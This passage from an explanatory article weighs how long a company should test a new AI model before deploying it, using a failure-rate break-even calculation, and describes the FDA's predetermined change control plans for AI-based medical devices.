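If the company instead tests for d days and switches only if the new model is better, it avoids nothing during the test and an average of 7.7 failures a day afterward. Over T days, testing is the better choice if

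7.7 × (T − d) > 5.4 × T

which gives T > 3.3d. A 30-day test is worthwhile only if the company would otherwise use the new model for more than about 100 days. A 7-day test pays for itself after 23. Since developers release new models every few months, a month of testing is hard to justify for work like this.

The answer changes if a bad release would do more harm than a good one would prevent. If the new model had a 23% chance of causing 50 extra failures a day instead of 10, switching immediately would add an average of 3.8 failures a day, and even a long test would be better. The calculation assumes that the test result is always right and that the company wouldn't notice a bad model without the test. Shorter tests are wrong more often, while good monitoring and a quick rollback make switching early less risky.

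### Change plans for medical devices

In most industries, developers and customers set these limits themselves and can drop them under pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal version for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

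According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumors in scans might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals. The maker could promise to release the new version only if a non-inferiority test shows that the percentage of tumors missed has risen by no more than 1 percentage point.

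The FDA published a draft of this guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. Its website now lists a final version dated August 2025. The guidance consists of recommendations, and the December 2024 version is marked as nonbinding. But a manufacturer may need a new application to change its device in ways the plan doesn't cover. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the 2025 guidance explains when a new application is needed and includes a flowchart for deciding.

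This improves on a private gate because the manufacturer has to commit to its tests before it knows the results, and can't quietly loosen them when a promising version fails. But the manufacturer also has to foresee its changes, which is realistic for a program that reads one kind of scan. It would be much harder for a device built on a general-purpose language model, whose developer may replace the whole model within months and change its behavior in ways the plan didn't describe.
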